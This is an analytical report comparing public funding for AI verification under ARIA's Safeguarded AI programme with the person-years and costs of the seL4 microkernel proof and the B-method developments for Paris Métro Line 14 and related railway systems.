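# Public funding for AI verification compared with what seL4 and the B-method cost

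## What is being compared, and in what units?

Formal verification means giving a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Engineers have applied it to working products for decades, but rarely to large ones, because it takes so much labour. A few landmark proofs took person-decades. Public bodies now want the same kind of assurance for artificial intelligence and for the software that AI systems write, and they fund the work for a few years at a time. The question is whether the money and time they offer are reasonable given what earlier proofs required.

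This report compares Safeguarded AI with two of those earlier efforts, seL4 and the B-method. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges over the hardware. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre, finished proving that its C code does what its specification describes. The B-method is a way of developing a program and its proof together, from an abstract description down to code. Its best-known use is the safety software that has driven the trains on Paris Métro Line 14 since 1998. Safeguarded AI is a £59m programme run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the goal as equipping AI-produced code, control systems and models with quantitative guarantees of correctness.

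### A program that sorts three numbers

Suppose a program must sort three whole numbers, held in variables a, b and c, into ascending order. It swaps a and b if a is greater than b, then swaps b and c if b is greater than c, then repeats the first step.

A programmer who forgot the last step might never notice. The shortened program sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly and runs every one of its lines in doing so. Add 1, 2, 3 as a second test and every condition has come out both true and false. Yet the program still turns 2, 3, 1 into 2, 1, 3. The kernel's developers have an even shorter example in *seL4*, their article on the proof: a single line of C for which two tests exercise every branch and miss a division by zero. Trying all inputs is hopeless. Three 32-bit integers can take 2^96 combinations of values, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 2.5 trillion years. (One could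 object that only the relative order matters, so that thirteen cases are enough, ties included. That is true, but the argument for it is already a proof.)

The specification needs two clauses. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same three numbers as the input, each as many times as before. Without the second clause, a program that always returns 0, 0, 0 would meet the specification. A proof would not expose the mistake, because it only checks the program against the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, likewise warns that verification of real systems removes bugs relative to a specification, which may itself be incomplete.

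The proof follows the program's steps in order. After the first step, b holds the larger of the first two numbers. After the second, c holds the largest of all three. After the third, a is no greater than b, and b is no greater than c because c still holds the largest number, so the numbers are in order. The program also satisfies the second clause, because it only swaps numbers, and swapping neither adds nor removes any. Each of these claims is a proof obligation, a logical statement that somebody must prove for one step of the development to be correct. Together they establish functional correctness, which means the program does everything its specification says and nothing else.

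A paragraph of prose is convincing enough for three numbers, but not for thousands of lines of code, so people write the argument in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, which mechanically checks every inference. Gerwin Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, put the seL4 proof at about 200,000 lines, too much for any one member of the team to keep in mind. Finding such a proof takes ingenuity, but checking it takes very little, and the part of Isabelle that does the checking is small. AI-written proofs can be useful because the checker works the same way whoever or whatever found the proof.

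So far a, b and c have been mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but machine integers do. Some programmers swap two variables by putting a + b into a, then a − b into b, then a − b into a. This always works with mathematical integers, but in C the sum may exceed the largest integer that the variable can hold. For ordinary signed integers, the C standard leaves the program's behavior undefined when that happens.

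Refinement, the technique for catching errors of this sort, means showing step by step that a more detailed description, down to code, behaves only as a more abstract one allows. The seL4 team did this by choosing a relation R between the states of the two descriptions. They then proved that whenever the two are in states related by R and the detailed one makes a move, the abstract one has some move that makes their states related by R again. The arithmetic swap fails this test because, when the sum overflows, the code can do things for which the abstract program has no matching move.

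Refinements also chain. If the C code refines the three-step design, and the design refines the specification, then the code refines the specification. The seL4 proof uses such a chain, with an executable design between the abstract specification and the C code.

A proof about C code assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully, that the processor does what its manual describes, and that the proof checker has no fault that affects the proof. The trusted computing base is everything one must assume correct for the proof to hold in practice. For the original seL4 proof, it included the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and the code that boots the kernel. *seL4* says that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and that an attacker should look at the assumptions instead.

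### Person-years, money and calendar time

Labour is the most useful of the three measures. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. Imperial College London's *Introduction to Costing and Pricing* counts a researcher who works full time on a project for three years as 3 person-years. Person-years are unaffected by inflation and exchange rates, so work done in Sydney in 2009 can be compared with work done in London in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because a year's work should yield more proof with today's tools than with those of 2005.

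Calendar time needs its own comparison because it depends on how many people can usefully work at once. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reported a later proof about seL4, that the kernel keeps one program's data confidential from another. The proof took about 40.7 person-months over 21 months, or just under two people on average. Four people would probably not have finished in half the time, because nearly half the labour went into reworking the specification and repairing older proofs, and presumably much of the new proof had to wait for that. A funder with a fixed end date can therefore run out of time before it runs out of money. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis by its director, Nora Ammann, gives the programme's span as mid-2024 to the end of 2027, about three and a half years.

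Money is what funders announce, and turning it into labour takes a conversion:

person-years = (budget − non-staff costs) ÷ loaded cost of a person-year

Non-staff costs are purchases specific to the project, such as large amounts of computing. The loaded cost is the total cost to an employer of one person-year: salary, tax and pension contributions, ordinary equipment, and a share of buildings and administration. No item should go into both, because it would be counted twice.

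For British universities, the loaded cost can be calculated from published staff costs and overhead rates. The University of Oxford (2026) gives applicants for a research fellowship staff costs ranging from £50,501 for a postdoctoral researcher at the bottom of the scale to £84,187 for a senior one at the top. According to the University of Cambridge, the full overhead rates apply to a full-time researcher regardless of seniority. The *Funding assurance programme*, published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which contains Britain's public research councils, gives the lower and upper quartiles of these rates across universities.

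| Cost per person-year, 2025–26 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, tax and pension | £50,501 | £84,187 |
| Indirect costs (administration, libraries, IT) | £57,503 | £68,839 |
| Buildings, at the non-laboratory rate | £7,328 | £11,707 |
| Total | £115,332 | £164,733 |

The range is therefore roughly £115,000 to £165,000, and for a junior researcher the overheads exceed the pay. The estimate is rough because it adds one university's pay scales to a whole sector's overheads. A government annex, *Exploration of the Costs of Research Methodology*, gives a higher figure to compare it with, about £214,000 per researcher. It divides everything British universities spent on research in 2020/21 by their number of full-time-equivalent researchers. That average includes laboratories and their equipment, which people who write proofs do not need.

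Suppose a university group wins £1m and spends £200,000 of it on computing. The remaining £800,000 buys about seven person-years at the low rate and a little under five at the high one. It would buy more person-years of doctoral students' time, because universities charge only part of the usual overheads for them.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

A programme budget is the sum a funder announces for a whole programme, and proof work may be a small part of it. ARIA's cybersecurity call shows how large the gap between budget and effort can be, even for a single team. ARIA offers each team that builds and verifies software about £2.5m to £3.5m for 10 to 15 months. It expects a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. A team with £3m and the full 15 months would have time for about seven cycles. Computing would then cost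 up to £1.4m, and the other £1.6m would pay for 10 to 14 person-years at university rates. But two to four people working for 15 months supply only 2.5 to 5 person-years.

Some of that gap may be spare money in the budget, but most of it probably reflects pay, because even a team of four would have about £320,000 per person-year. ARIA wants "high-calibre" specialists and invites companies to apply, so the university range is best treated as a minimum for such teams, and a known headcount is more reliable than the formula. The same £20m call also sets aside £2m to £3m for a team to attack the finished systems, which is useful work but produces no proofs.

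What a published total includes matters just as much. Totals for seL4 range from the developers' figure of about 20 person-years for the proof to the 27 quoted in ARIA's call. A first proof also includes the work of building tools that later projects can reuse. *seL4* attributes about nine of the 20 person-years to such tools, which include languages, libraries and proof automation. The later confidentiality proof took about three and a half person-years because it built on the earlier result. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving the property directly about the C code would have taken at least 20. The fair comparison for a new project therefore depends on whether its tools already exist. Much of Safeguarded AI's work consists of building them, so the effort of a first proof is the better guide for that part.

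Everybody reports lines of code, but they measure size and are a poor guide to how hard the code is to verify. Klein explained that a microkernel is hard to verify for its length because it lacks the modularity and strong internal abstractions that let a prover deal with one part at a time. He expected ordinary application code to be a much better target. Within seL4 itself, one change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. The line count also depends on which code is included. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof covers 7,500 of them, so the cost per line is 16% higher if only the covered lines are counted.

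Prices also change over time. In UKRI's *TRAC Quartile Rates* (2021), the quartiles for indirect costs in 2020–21 were £45,662 and £55,650, and five years later they were about a quarter higher. No official index tracks the price of research, so the usual substitute is the GDP deflator, which covers the whole economy. Even after that correction, university research spending per researcher rose by 6.2% between 2014/15 and 2020/21, according to the government annex. Some of the rise may reflect more ambitious research rather than more expensive inputs, but the data cannot separate the two. The Australians spent Australian dollars and the French spent francs, and converting at the old exchange rate and then adding British inflation gives a different answer from adding local inflation first and converting at today's rate. Adjusted figures for old projects are therefore accurate to little more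 than an order of magnitude.

The Paris Métro's operator, RATP, is publicly owned, but it paid for Line 14 as a customer that needed a railway to open and carry passengers. Its contracts covered equipment, installation and testing as well as software, and the proofs were one part of the software work. A research funder such as ARIA pays for work that might produce a new method, and can accept that some projects will fail. Because the price of the Métro's control system doesn't show what the proofs cost, a research grant should be compared with the person-years that engineers spent on the proofs.

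## What did the seL4 proof cost, and how long did it take?

Writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. Proving that its C code does what its specification describes took another 20.5 person-years, including building the tools the team needed first. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. Design and proof ran side by side for four and a quarter years, from April 2005 to July 2009, which is equivalent to about five people working full time.

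The effort figures come from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Toby Murray (2015), one of its authors, called the paper the authoritative source in a message to the project's mailing list. The original figure of 20.5 person-years is a rough estimate, which the team considers conservative. For some of the later proofs, however, the team counted every contributor's effort week by week.

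### Where the labour went

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel: prototype in Haskell | 2.0 |
| Kernel: C code | 0.2 |
| Reusable tools, languages, proof automation and libraries | 9.0 |
| Specification and executable design, in Isabelle | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design refines the specification | 8.0 |
| Proof that the C code refines the design | 3.0 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The developers wrote their prototype in Haskell, a language close enough to mathematics for a program to translate it into Isabelle. The translation became the executable design between the specification and the C code. They then rewrote the prototype in C by hand and had a first version after three weeks. Shipping the Haskell version would have meant verifying a runtime system much bigger than the kernel.

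Proving that the design refines the specification took eight person-years, nearly three times as long as proving that the C code refines the design. About 80% of that effort went into invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every operation of the kernel. For example, the kernel keeps lists in which each item points to both its neighbours, and one invariant is that these pointers agree. The team had to prove that the functions that edit the lists preserve this invariant, and that no other function corrupts a list. They proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated.

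Deleting an object involves some of the hardest invariants. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, nothing in the system may still refer to the object that was there. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel can instead check a single pointer in a tree that records which access rights derive from which. To prove that this check is enough, the team needed a chain of invariants about what every object in memory may refer to, and had to prove that deletion preserves those invariants too.

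Some of the labour went into changing the kernel. The design proof led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the design, roughly half of them to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier. The C proof found 144 bugs after testing and student projects had found 16. The people writing the proof could ask the developers to rearrange awkward code, and Klein and his co-authors thought this essential to finishing in the time they had. A team verifying somebody else's finished program can't do this, so seL4's figures are probably too low for such work.

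### Twenty, 25 or 27 person-years?

The usual figure of 20 covers the proof and its tools but not the kernel. Murray explained that 25 was the raw total people often quoted around 2012. Klein used it for all parts of the project, including exploratory work and models that the final proof did not need. The 27 in ARIA's call is probably a sum from the 2014 article: 22.7 for the kernel and its proof, 0.4 for a proof about an optimisation and 4.1 for proofs about security come to 27.2. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put seL4 at only 13, presumably by leaving out the tools. (They put CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, at 3.)

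The team expected a repeat to take much less work. *seL4* forecasts six person-years of proof and two of development for a similar kernel. Klein put the total at eight to ten person-years for the same team, and *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives a figure of under ten. Much of the reduction comes from tools that already exist. The rest comes from experience, which the team expected to cut the kernel-specific proof from 11 person-years to six. A new team could download the tools but would lack the experience, so 11 person-years is a safer guess for its proof work than six.

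### What "less than $400 per line" leaves out

The 2014 article puts the cost of the 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of code, which comes to about $3.1m for 8,700 lines, or $139,000 per person-year. Gernot Heiser, who led the research group, rounded the cost per line to "less than $400" in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) and said this excluded one-off investments in tools and proof libraries. That seems to be a slip, because the 22.7 person-years include nine for those investments. Without those nine person-years, the same rate gives about $220 per line.

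The figure leaves out everything the team proved after 2009. The article puts the cost of the security proofs at a further $78 per line. Including all the later proofs, the total rises to about 31 person-years of labour, which at $139,000 per person-year costs about $500 per line. That total excludes maintenance.

The price of labour matters even more. Klein had earlier estimated $700 per line for 25 person-years of work, or about $244,000 per person-year. The 2014 estimate was almost 50% lower per line, though it counted only a tenth less labour. At British university rates for 2025–26, the 22.7 person-years would cost between £2.6m and £3.7m.

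The team often compared its costs with those of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, with seven levels of assurance. An industry rule of thumb puts level six at $1,000 per line, or $8.7m for a program of seL4's size. The team's 2009 article gives $10,000 and $87m, which the team later called an embarrassing typo. According to Heiser, Green Hills, which has its own certified kernel, estimated about $1,000 per line for the whole process from design to certification. The rule of thumb may be little more than that one vendor's estimate.

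On these numbers, seL4 cost about a third as much and came with better evidence, since even level seven does not require a formal proof linking the design to the code. But only the $1,000 includes the cost of an evaluation and a certificate. Klein conceded that the comparison is "not entirely fair", but argued that functional correctness is, if anything, harder to prove than one particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification anyway. At his earlier price of $700, seL4 would be only 30% cheaper.

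The comparison with ordinary software also depends on which total one uses. SLOCCount, a program that estimates effort from the number of lines, gives four person-years for a conventionally engineered kernel of this size. The eight person-years forecast for a repeat is twice that, and the 22.7 that the team spent is more than five times as much. This is probably why the 2014 article gives a factor of two and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives a factor of five. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014), Potts, Bourquin and colleagues estimated that a repeat would cost around $200 per line and called this comparable to low-assurance software. Several of them worked for General Dynamics, which planned to sell products that use seL4.

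### The calendar, and who paid

seL4 belongs to the L4 family of kernels, which dates from the 1990s, and its designers had already built a predecessor that manufacturers put into billions of devices. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA had also tried to prove a kernel correct. It spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix, and finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. The records of seL4 begin in November 2004 with a pilot project.

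| Work | Calendar time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and proof of functional correctness | April 2005 to July 2009 | 22.7 |
| Fast path for messages between programs | 7 months | 0.4 |
| Integrity | Busiest around February 2011 | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 21 months, to November 2012 | 3.4 |
| Model of access rights, linked to the specification | 9 months for the linking proof | 2.0 |
| Machine code | 20 months | 2.0 |

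The integrity proof shows that a program cannot change data without permission. It took only 7.4 person-months because refinement preserves this property, so the team could prove it for the short abstract specification and the result also held for the C code. They estimated that a proof directly about the code would have taken ten times as long.

Refinement does not preserve confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets the kernel pick either of two free slots. Code that picks the left slot when a secret is 0 and the right slot when it is 1 satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. So the team had to remove such choices from the specification wherever programs could observe them. That rework and the repairs to older proofs took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months.

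The machine-code proof removed the compiler from the trusted computing base. Two people at different institutions built tools to check that the compiler's output matched the C code, rather than verifying the compiler itself. They spent about 1.5 and 0.5 person-years on this, but the total is approximate because both were also doing other work.

Australian taxpayers funded most of this work. NICTA received its money from the federal communications department and the Australian Research Council, through a programme for a national centre of excellence in information technology. From about 2012 the US military's research agency, DARPA, also paid for work that built on seL4. By 2017 NICTA had become part of Data61, a division of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, where the core of the team worked. No customer was waiting for the kernel in 2005, and the funding lasted long enough for the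 team to spend several years building tools before they had a result.

### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. When developers change the kernel, somebody has to repair every part of the proof that depended on the old version. This can take anywhere from days to years.

| Change to seL4 | Time to make it | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2 to 3 days |
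| System call that combines existing ones | A day | About a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

The interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37%, and repairing the proof took about a third of the time the team had spent on verification until then. The reply permissions affected less than 5% of the code but took a lot of work, because the kernel creates and deletes them while it handles a message, and many invariants assumed that it did this only under carefully controlled conditions. Some conditions the new proof needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

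Verification saves the time developers would spend fixing implementation bugs, which is much of their time on ordinary software. A verified kernel has no such bugs as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

Klein and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that they could not quantify maintenance costs in general, but the proof's growth allows a very rough guess. The proof grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 in 2014 and more than 600,000 by 2017. The original team wrote about 165,000 lines by hand in 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year. At that pace, another 400,000 lines would take about 27 person-years, of which the later proofs listed above account for about eight. The guess is very rough because some of the new lines concern programs that run on top of the kernel, and because a repair can take months without making the proof any longer.

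### How effort grows with size

A manager who wants to verify another system needs to predict how much effort it will take. Klein and colleagues checked seL4's records to see what would have predicted the effort for its proof.

For the operations that programs can request from the seL4 kernel, the length of the C code had a correlation of 0.92 with the length of the abstract specification and 0.95 with the length of the executable design. Function points, a standard industry measure of how much a program does, predicted code length poorly, with a correlation of 0.19. A specification can therefore give an early estimate of how much code there will be.

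Labour was proportional to the length of the proof. Across six proofs and three specifications, a straight line explained 91% of the variation in person-weeks. In a separate sample of 24 individual contributions, a straight line explained 93%, but its slope was significantly different. Lines of proof are therefore a fair measure of labour within a project, but the number of lines produced per person-week can differ between projects.

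The length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved. Here the researchers looked at every lemma in six projects, four from seL4 and two from a public archive of Isabelle proofs. They measured a statement by the number of distinct definitions it involved. Putting the results together gives:

proof length ≈ a × (statement size)²

labour ≈ b × proof length ≈ ab × (statement size)²

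The constants a and b vary between projects. Doubling the size of the statement would quadruple the labour. If the same rule held for whole specifications, a system as interconnected as seL4 but with a specification twice as long would need about 44 person-years of proof specific to that system, compared with 11 for seL4.

That last step goes beyond the evidence, because the study measured individual lemmas by their definitions, while the specification of a whole system is normally measured in lines. The fit also relied on hindsight. The researchers ignored any definition that appeared in a statement but not in its finished proof, and in most cases the correlation was much weaker without this correction. A manager making a forecast has no finished proof to consult. Klein and colleagues thought an experienced engineer could guess which definitions would prove irrelevant, but they did not test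 this. A later study of the whole archive found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of some 200 projects, though software proofs were prominent among those 50. It seems safe to conclude that labour grows faster than the size of the specification, but not that it always grows with the square of that size.

### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Researchers often report progress as a fall in the number of lines of proof per line of code. Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) attacks this practice, also using a sorting program as the example. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input leaves the code unchanged but makes the proof longer, so a project can improve its ratio by proving less.

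Heiser took a comparison from a recent paper that gave only ratios, and obtained the sizes used to calculate them. He left two of the systems anonymous because he did not want to single out the paper's authors. The last column, calculated from his figures, adjusts for a quadratic relation between specification size and proof size.

| System | Method | Code (1,000 lines) | Specification (1,000 lines) | Proof (1,000 lines) | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
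|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Automated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Anonymous, small | Automated | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Anonymous, larger | Automated | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

By the usual ratio, SeKVM needed a third as much proof as seL4. Adjusted for the size of the specification, the two needed about the same amount. Ironclad and the larger anonymous system still needed much less, because their developers left much of the work to automated solvers. Heiser warns that such solvers can handle only fairly simple specifications.

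He has an interest in the outcome, since the correction makes his own kernel look better. Six systems are also too few to establish a law, and CertiKOS and the small anonymous system don't fit the quadratic pattern at all. But his objection to the ratio doesn't depend on that pattern, only on the claim that a fuller specification of the same code takes more proof, which is hard to dispute.

If effort does grow with the square of the specification's size, dividing a system into parts should save a great deal of work. Four equal parts would each take a sixteenth of the effort, so together they would take a quarter. Real savings would be smaller, because the parts need specifications for their interfaces and somebody has to prove that they work together. Some evidence supports the idea, though it comes from just 500 lines of code. Members of the group verified two functions of a file system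 called BilbyFS at about 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The file system was modular, but they had also written it in a language that comes with an automatic proof of its translation into C, so modularity explains only part of the difference.

Heiser, like Klein, considers seL4 too interconnected to divide this way. He does not expect anyone to verify a truly similar kernel "at significantly less cost anytime soon". That is hard to reconcile with his team's 2009 forecast that a repeat would take eight person-years, unless he was thinking only of the 11 person-years spent on the kernel-specific proof.

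### From a kernel to a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether verified software would keep attackers out of real vehicles. The agency published its call for proposals in February 2012 and ran the programme in three 18-month phases, four and a half years in all. Its budget is unconfirmed, so HACMS is evidence of how long such work takes and what it achieves, but not of what it costs.

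At the start, DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with each vehicle, along with its documentation and source code. According to Fisher and colleagues, the attackers found serious vulnerabilities in every one. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. After 16 months they handed over a new version that had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and kept almost all of the original functions. The attackers had another six weeks and access to the source code, but failed to break in. Hardware attacks and physical access were not allowed.

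The researchers wrote eighty thousand lines, nine times the size of seL4, in about a third of the time the kernel took. They were faster because they proved much less about each line. They wrote much of the code in a new language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the aircraft ignores malformed messages and messages from unauthorised senders. They did not prove that the flight software does everything its specification says. At this stage the quadcopter ran a simpler operating system from the same Australian group instead of seL4.

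The test of seL4 used a much larger aircraft, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its mission computer ran seL4, which kept the critical software separate from unverified programs running on Linux. The organisers assumed that an attacker would eventually get into Linux, so they gave the attackers full control of it from the start. According to Klein and colleagues, the attackers could not get out of Linux or disturb the rest of the system. This protection did not require verifying Linux's millions of lines of code.

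## What did the B-method cost on the Paris Métro, and how long did it take?

Interactive proof for the safety software of Paris Métro Line 14, a program of 86,000 lines, took about seven person-months. That figure covers only the proofs that a computer couldn't find automatically, and Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the B-method, calculated it afterwards from an assumed pace of work. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the figure for seL4, which is a tenth of the size and whose proof took 11 person-years, not counting tools. Neither the Métro's operator nor its supplier seems to have published the total labour.

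### How a B development works

An engineer starts with an abstract machine, which describes data, the operations that change the data, and an invariant that every operation must preserve. The engineer then refines the machine in stages, adding detail until the last version uses only B0, a part of the B language simple enough for a tool to translate into code. The tool's output is in Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. At each stage a tool generates the proof obligations.

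Suppose the software must open a train's doors only when the train has stopped. The abstract machine could look like this:

- Variables: speed, a whole number of millimetres per second, and doors, which are open or closed
- Invariant: doors = open ⇒ speed = 0
- At the start: speed = 0 and doors = closed
- open_doors: if speed = 0, then doors := open
- close_doors: doors := closed
- drive(v): if doors = closed, then speed := v

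To find the obligation for an operation, the tool substitutes the new values into the invariant. The operation open_doors changes the doors to open, and does so only if the speed is 0, so the engineer must prove:

speed = 0 ⇒ (open = open ⇒ speed = 0)

This is trivially true, and an automatic prover proves it immediately. In drive(v) the doors are closed and stay closed, so the invariant holds for any v. If the engineer forgot to check the doors in drive(v), the obligation would become "if the doors are open, then v = 0". That is false for a train that drives off with its doors open, so no prover could prove it.

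Now suppose a refinement stores the speed in whole centimetres per second, rounded down, and opens the doors when the stored speed is 0. The engineer has to state how the two versions of the data correspond, here that stored is speed ÷ 10, rounded down. The refined operation may open the doors only when the abstract one would, so the engineer must prove:

stored = 0 ⇒ speed = 0

A train moving at 7 millimetres per second has a stored speed of 0, so the proof fails. Rounding up instead of down fixes the mistake, because the stored speed is then 0 only if the train has stopped. An automatic prover might still fail to handle the division, and the engineer would then have to guide it step by step, which is called interactive proof.

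Real models work the same way. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), a set of slides on the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, describes a program that records which track sections may have a train on them. The abstract model stores these sections as a set, and the refinement stores them as an array with one true-or-false entry for each section. The engineers had to prove that every operation on the array matches the corresponding operation on the set.

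People still have to check the abstract model against the requirements. In *The Big Picture*, Lecomte (2021) mentions a completely proved train-control program that could not stop a train precisely at a station. The error was in the specification, which engineers had derived from an older, hard-wired system.

### SACEM, before there were tools

The B-method grew out of SACEM, a system that protects trains on Line A of the RER, the regional railway that crosses Paris. The line was so crowded that its operators, RATP and the national railway SNCF, wanted a train every 2 minutes instead of every 2½. This would raise capacity by 25% and avoid the need for another line. It also meant relying on software for safety, which no French railway had done before.

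Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed the developers and RATP in 1992. The project had taken 315,000 person-hours, including 170,000 for a prototype. Formal methods took 120,000 of the total, for about 9,000 lines of verified code. Assuming 1,700 working hours a year, those 120,000 hours are about 70 person-years, more than three times what seL4's proof and tools took for a similar number of lines.

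The engineers did most of this by hand. For each procedure in the program, they wrote down what had to be true before it ran and what would be true afterwards, then proved that the code met this description. This gave them three sets of proved software, but they did not know whether the sets were consistent with each other. A team of ten then respecified the system in B, also without a tool, working from the top down until their specification reached the statements about individual procedures.

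This second check found about 20 errors that testing had missed. Pelhate, who was in charge of safety software at RATP, writes in *B* (2001) that it delayed the opening by a year. The proof did not replace any tests. Of the effort spent checking the software, proof took 32%, respecification 22% and testing 46%.

The cost per line is less certain than the labour because sources disagree about how much code there was. Craigen and his co-authors counted 15,000 lines, including 6,000 that were not critical to safety, while *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) gives more than 60,000. If the larger figure is right and most of those lines had proofs, SACEM cost less per line than seL4.

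GEC Alsthom, which led the SACEM consortium, next used B from the start on KVS, a speed-control system for SNCF. The project took around 30,000 person-hours, or 18 person-years, excluding hardware, and the system was due to enter service at the end of 1992, after four years. This is the closest figure to a published total for an early B project, but the developers gave up part of the proof to meet their deadlines.

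### Line 14

RATP concluded from SACEM that proof could find dangerous errors that tests missed, but that proof required proper tools. According to *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), RATP began paying in 1993 to turn a prototype into an industrial product, Atelier B. In 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the train-protection software of Météor, the project that became Line 14.

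Lecomte put the cost of the tool programme at about €3m over five years, shared by RATP, SNCF and INRETS, a public institute for transport research. Even at today's British university rates, that would pay for 16 to 23 person-years, and it would have paid for more in the 1990s, when salaries were much lower. The tool programme was therefore probably at least twice as large as seL4's, which took nine person-years, and it built on earlier work.

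Matra used B only for the safety-critical part, about a third of the software. This part controls when trains run and stop, and when the doors of the trains and platforms open. It runs on computers in the trains and along the track, and on one computer for the whole line. Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, compared it with the Roissy shuttle, which came nine years later:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
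|---|---|---|
| Year of opening | 1998 | 2007 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from B | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share needing interactive proof | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Interactive proof, person-months | 7.1 | 4.6 |

(Some accounts give Line 14 150,000 lines of Ada. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, explain that this includes data about the track and trains as well as code.)

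The last row is calculated from Abrial's assumption that an engineer completes 15 interactive proofs a day and works 21 days a month. For Line 14, 8.1% of 27,800 obligations is about 2,250 proofs, which would take 150 days, or about 7 person-months. But Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, says the automatic prover handled only 83% of the obligations. That would leave about 4,700 for the engineers, or 15 person-months at the same pace. The two figures may differ because one was counted before the engineers added their own rules to the prover and the other after.

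The proof replaced the lower levels of testing. Matra dropped unit tests, which check each piece of a program separately, and tested only whether the software as a whole performed its functions. RATP, the operator, also ran its own function tests, using models it had built independently of Matra's, so it still paid for two rounds of function testing.

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that its software had never needed modification, and Leuschel reported in 2021 that it was still at version 1.0 and that software had caused no problems. These reports come from people with a stake in the method. RATP chose it, Lecomte's company sells the tool, and Leuschel develops another tool for B. But a serious failure on a driverless metro that carries hundreds of thousands of people a day would have been hard to hide. The software may still have had small bugs that nobody thought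 worth fixing.

The line gained an eighth station by 2007 without a new version of the software. This was probably possible because Matra had kept the description of the line in separate data files. Mistakes in those files could still cause an accident even if the engineers had proved the code correct, so RATP had to build other tools to check the files.

### What the Roissy shuttle saved, and what it didn't

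Compared with Line 14, the Roissy software had 84% more Ada code and 57% more proof obligations but needed about a third less interactive proof. Abrial rounds this to twice the code for half the proving time, which slightly overstates the improvement.

Most of the saving came from a tool that refined models semi-automatically. Siemens, which had taken over Matra's business, had collected standard ways of turning abstract data and operations into code, such as replacing a set with an array. The tool applied them and wrote 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B. The resulting code was about 10% less efficient, which Siemens was happy to accept because development was much cheaper. Proofs were also reusable, with 61 generic scripts handling about 2,000 obligations. The 1,400 obligations left for interactive proof needed 745 scripts.

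Some of this reuse was risky because the project relied on 290 proof rules, and a single false rule could let the prover accept a false statement. An automatic prover checked 243 rules, and engineers checked 27 with some help from a tool and the last 20 by hand. Those 20 rules are part of the trusted computing base. Isabelle's small checker avoids this problem.

Siemens also reused the requirements, adapting them from Chicago's O'Hare airport shuttle, which has no comparable computers along the track. This caused problems that the engineers discovered only while building the model.

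The slides on Roissy give the labour for the B software in percentages, without a total. Multiplying out their subtotals gives this breakdown:

| Work on the Roissy shuttle | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Abstract model: questions and study of documents | 18% |
| Abstract model: proof | 16% |
| Abstract model: inspections | 5% |
| Abstract model: everything else | 16% |
| Concrete model: proof | 11% |
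| Concrete model: everything else | 13% |
| Starting up, management and finishing | 21% |

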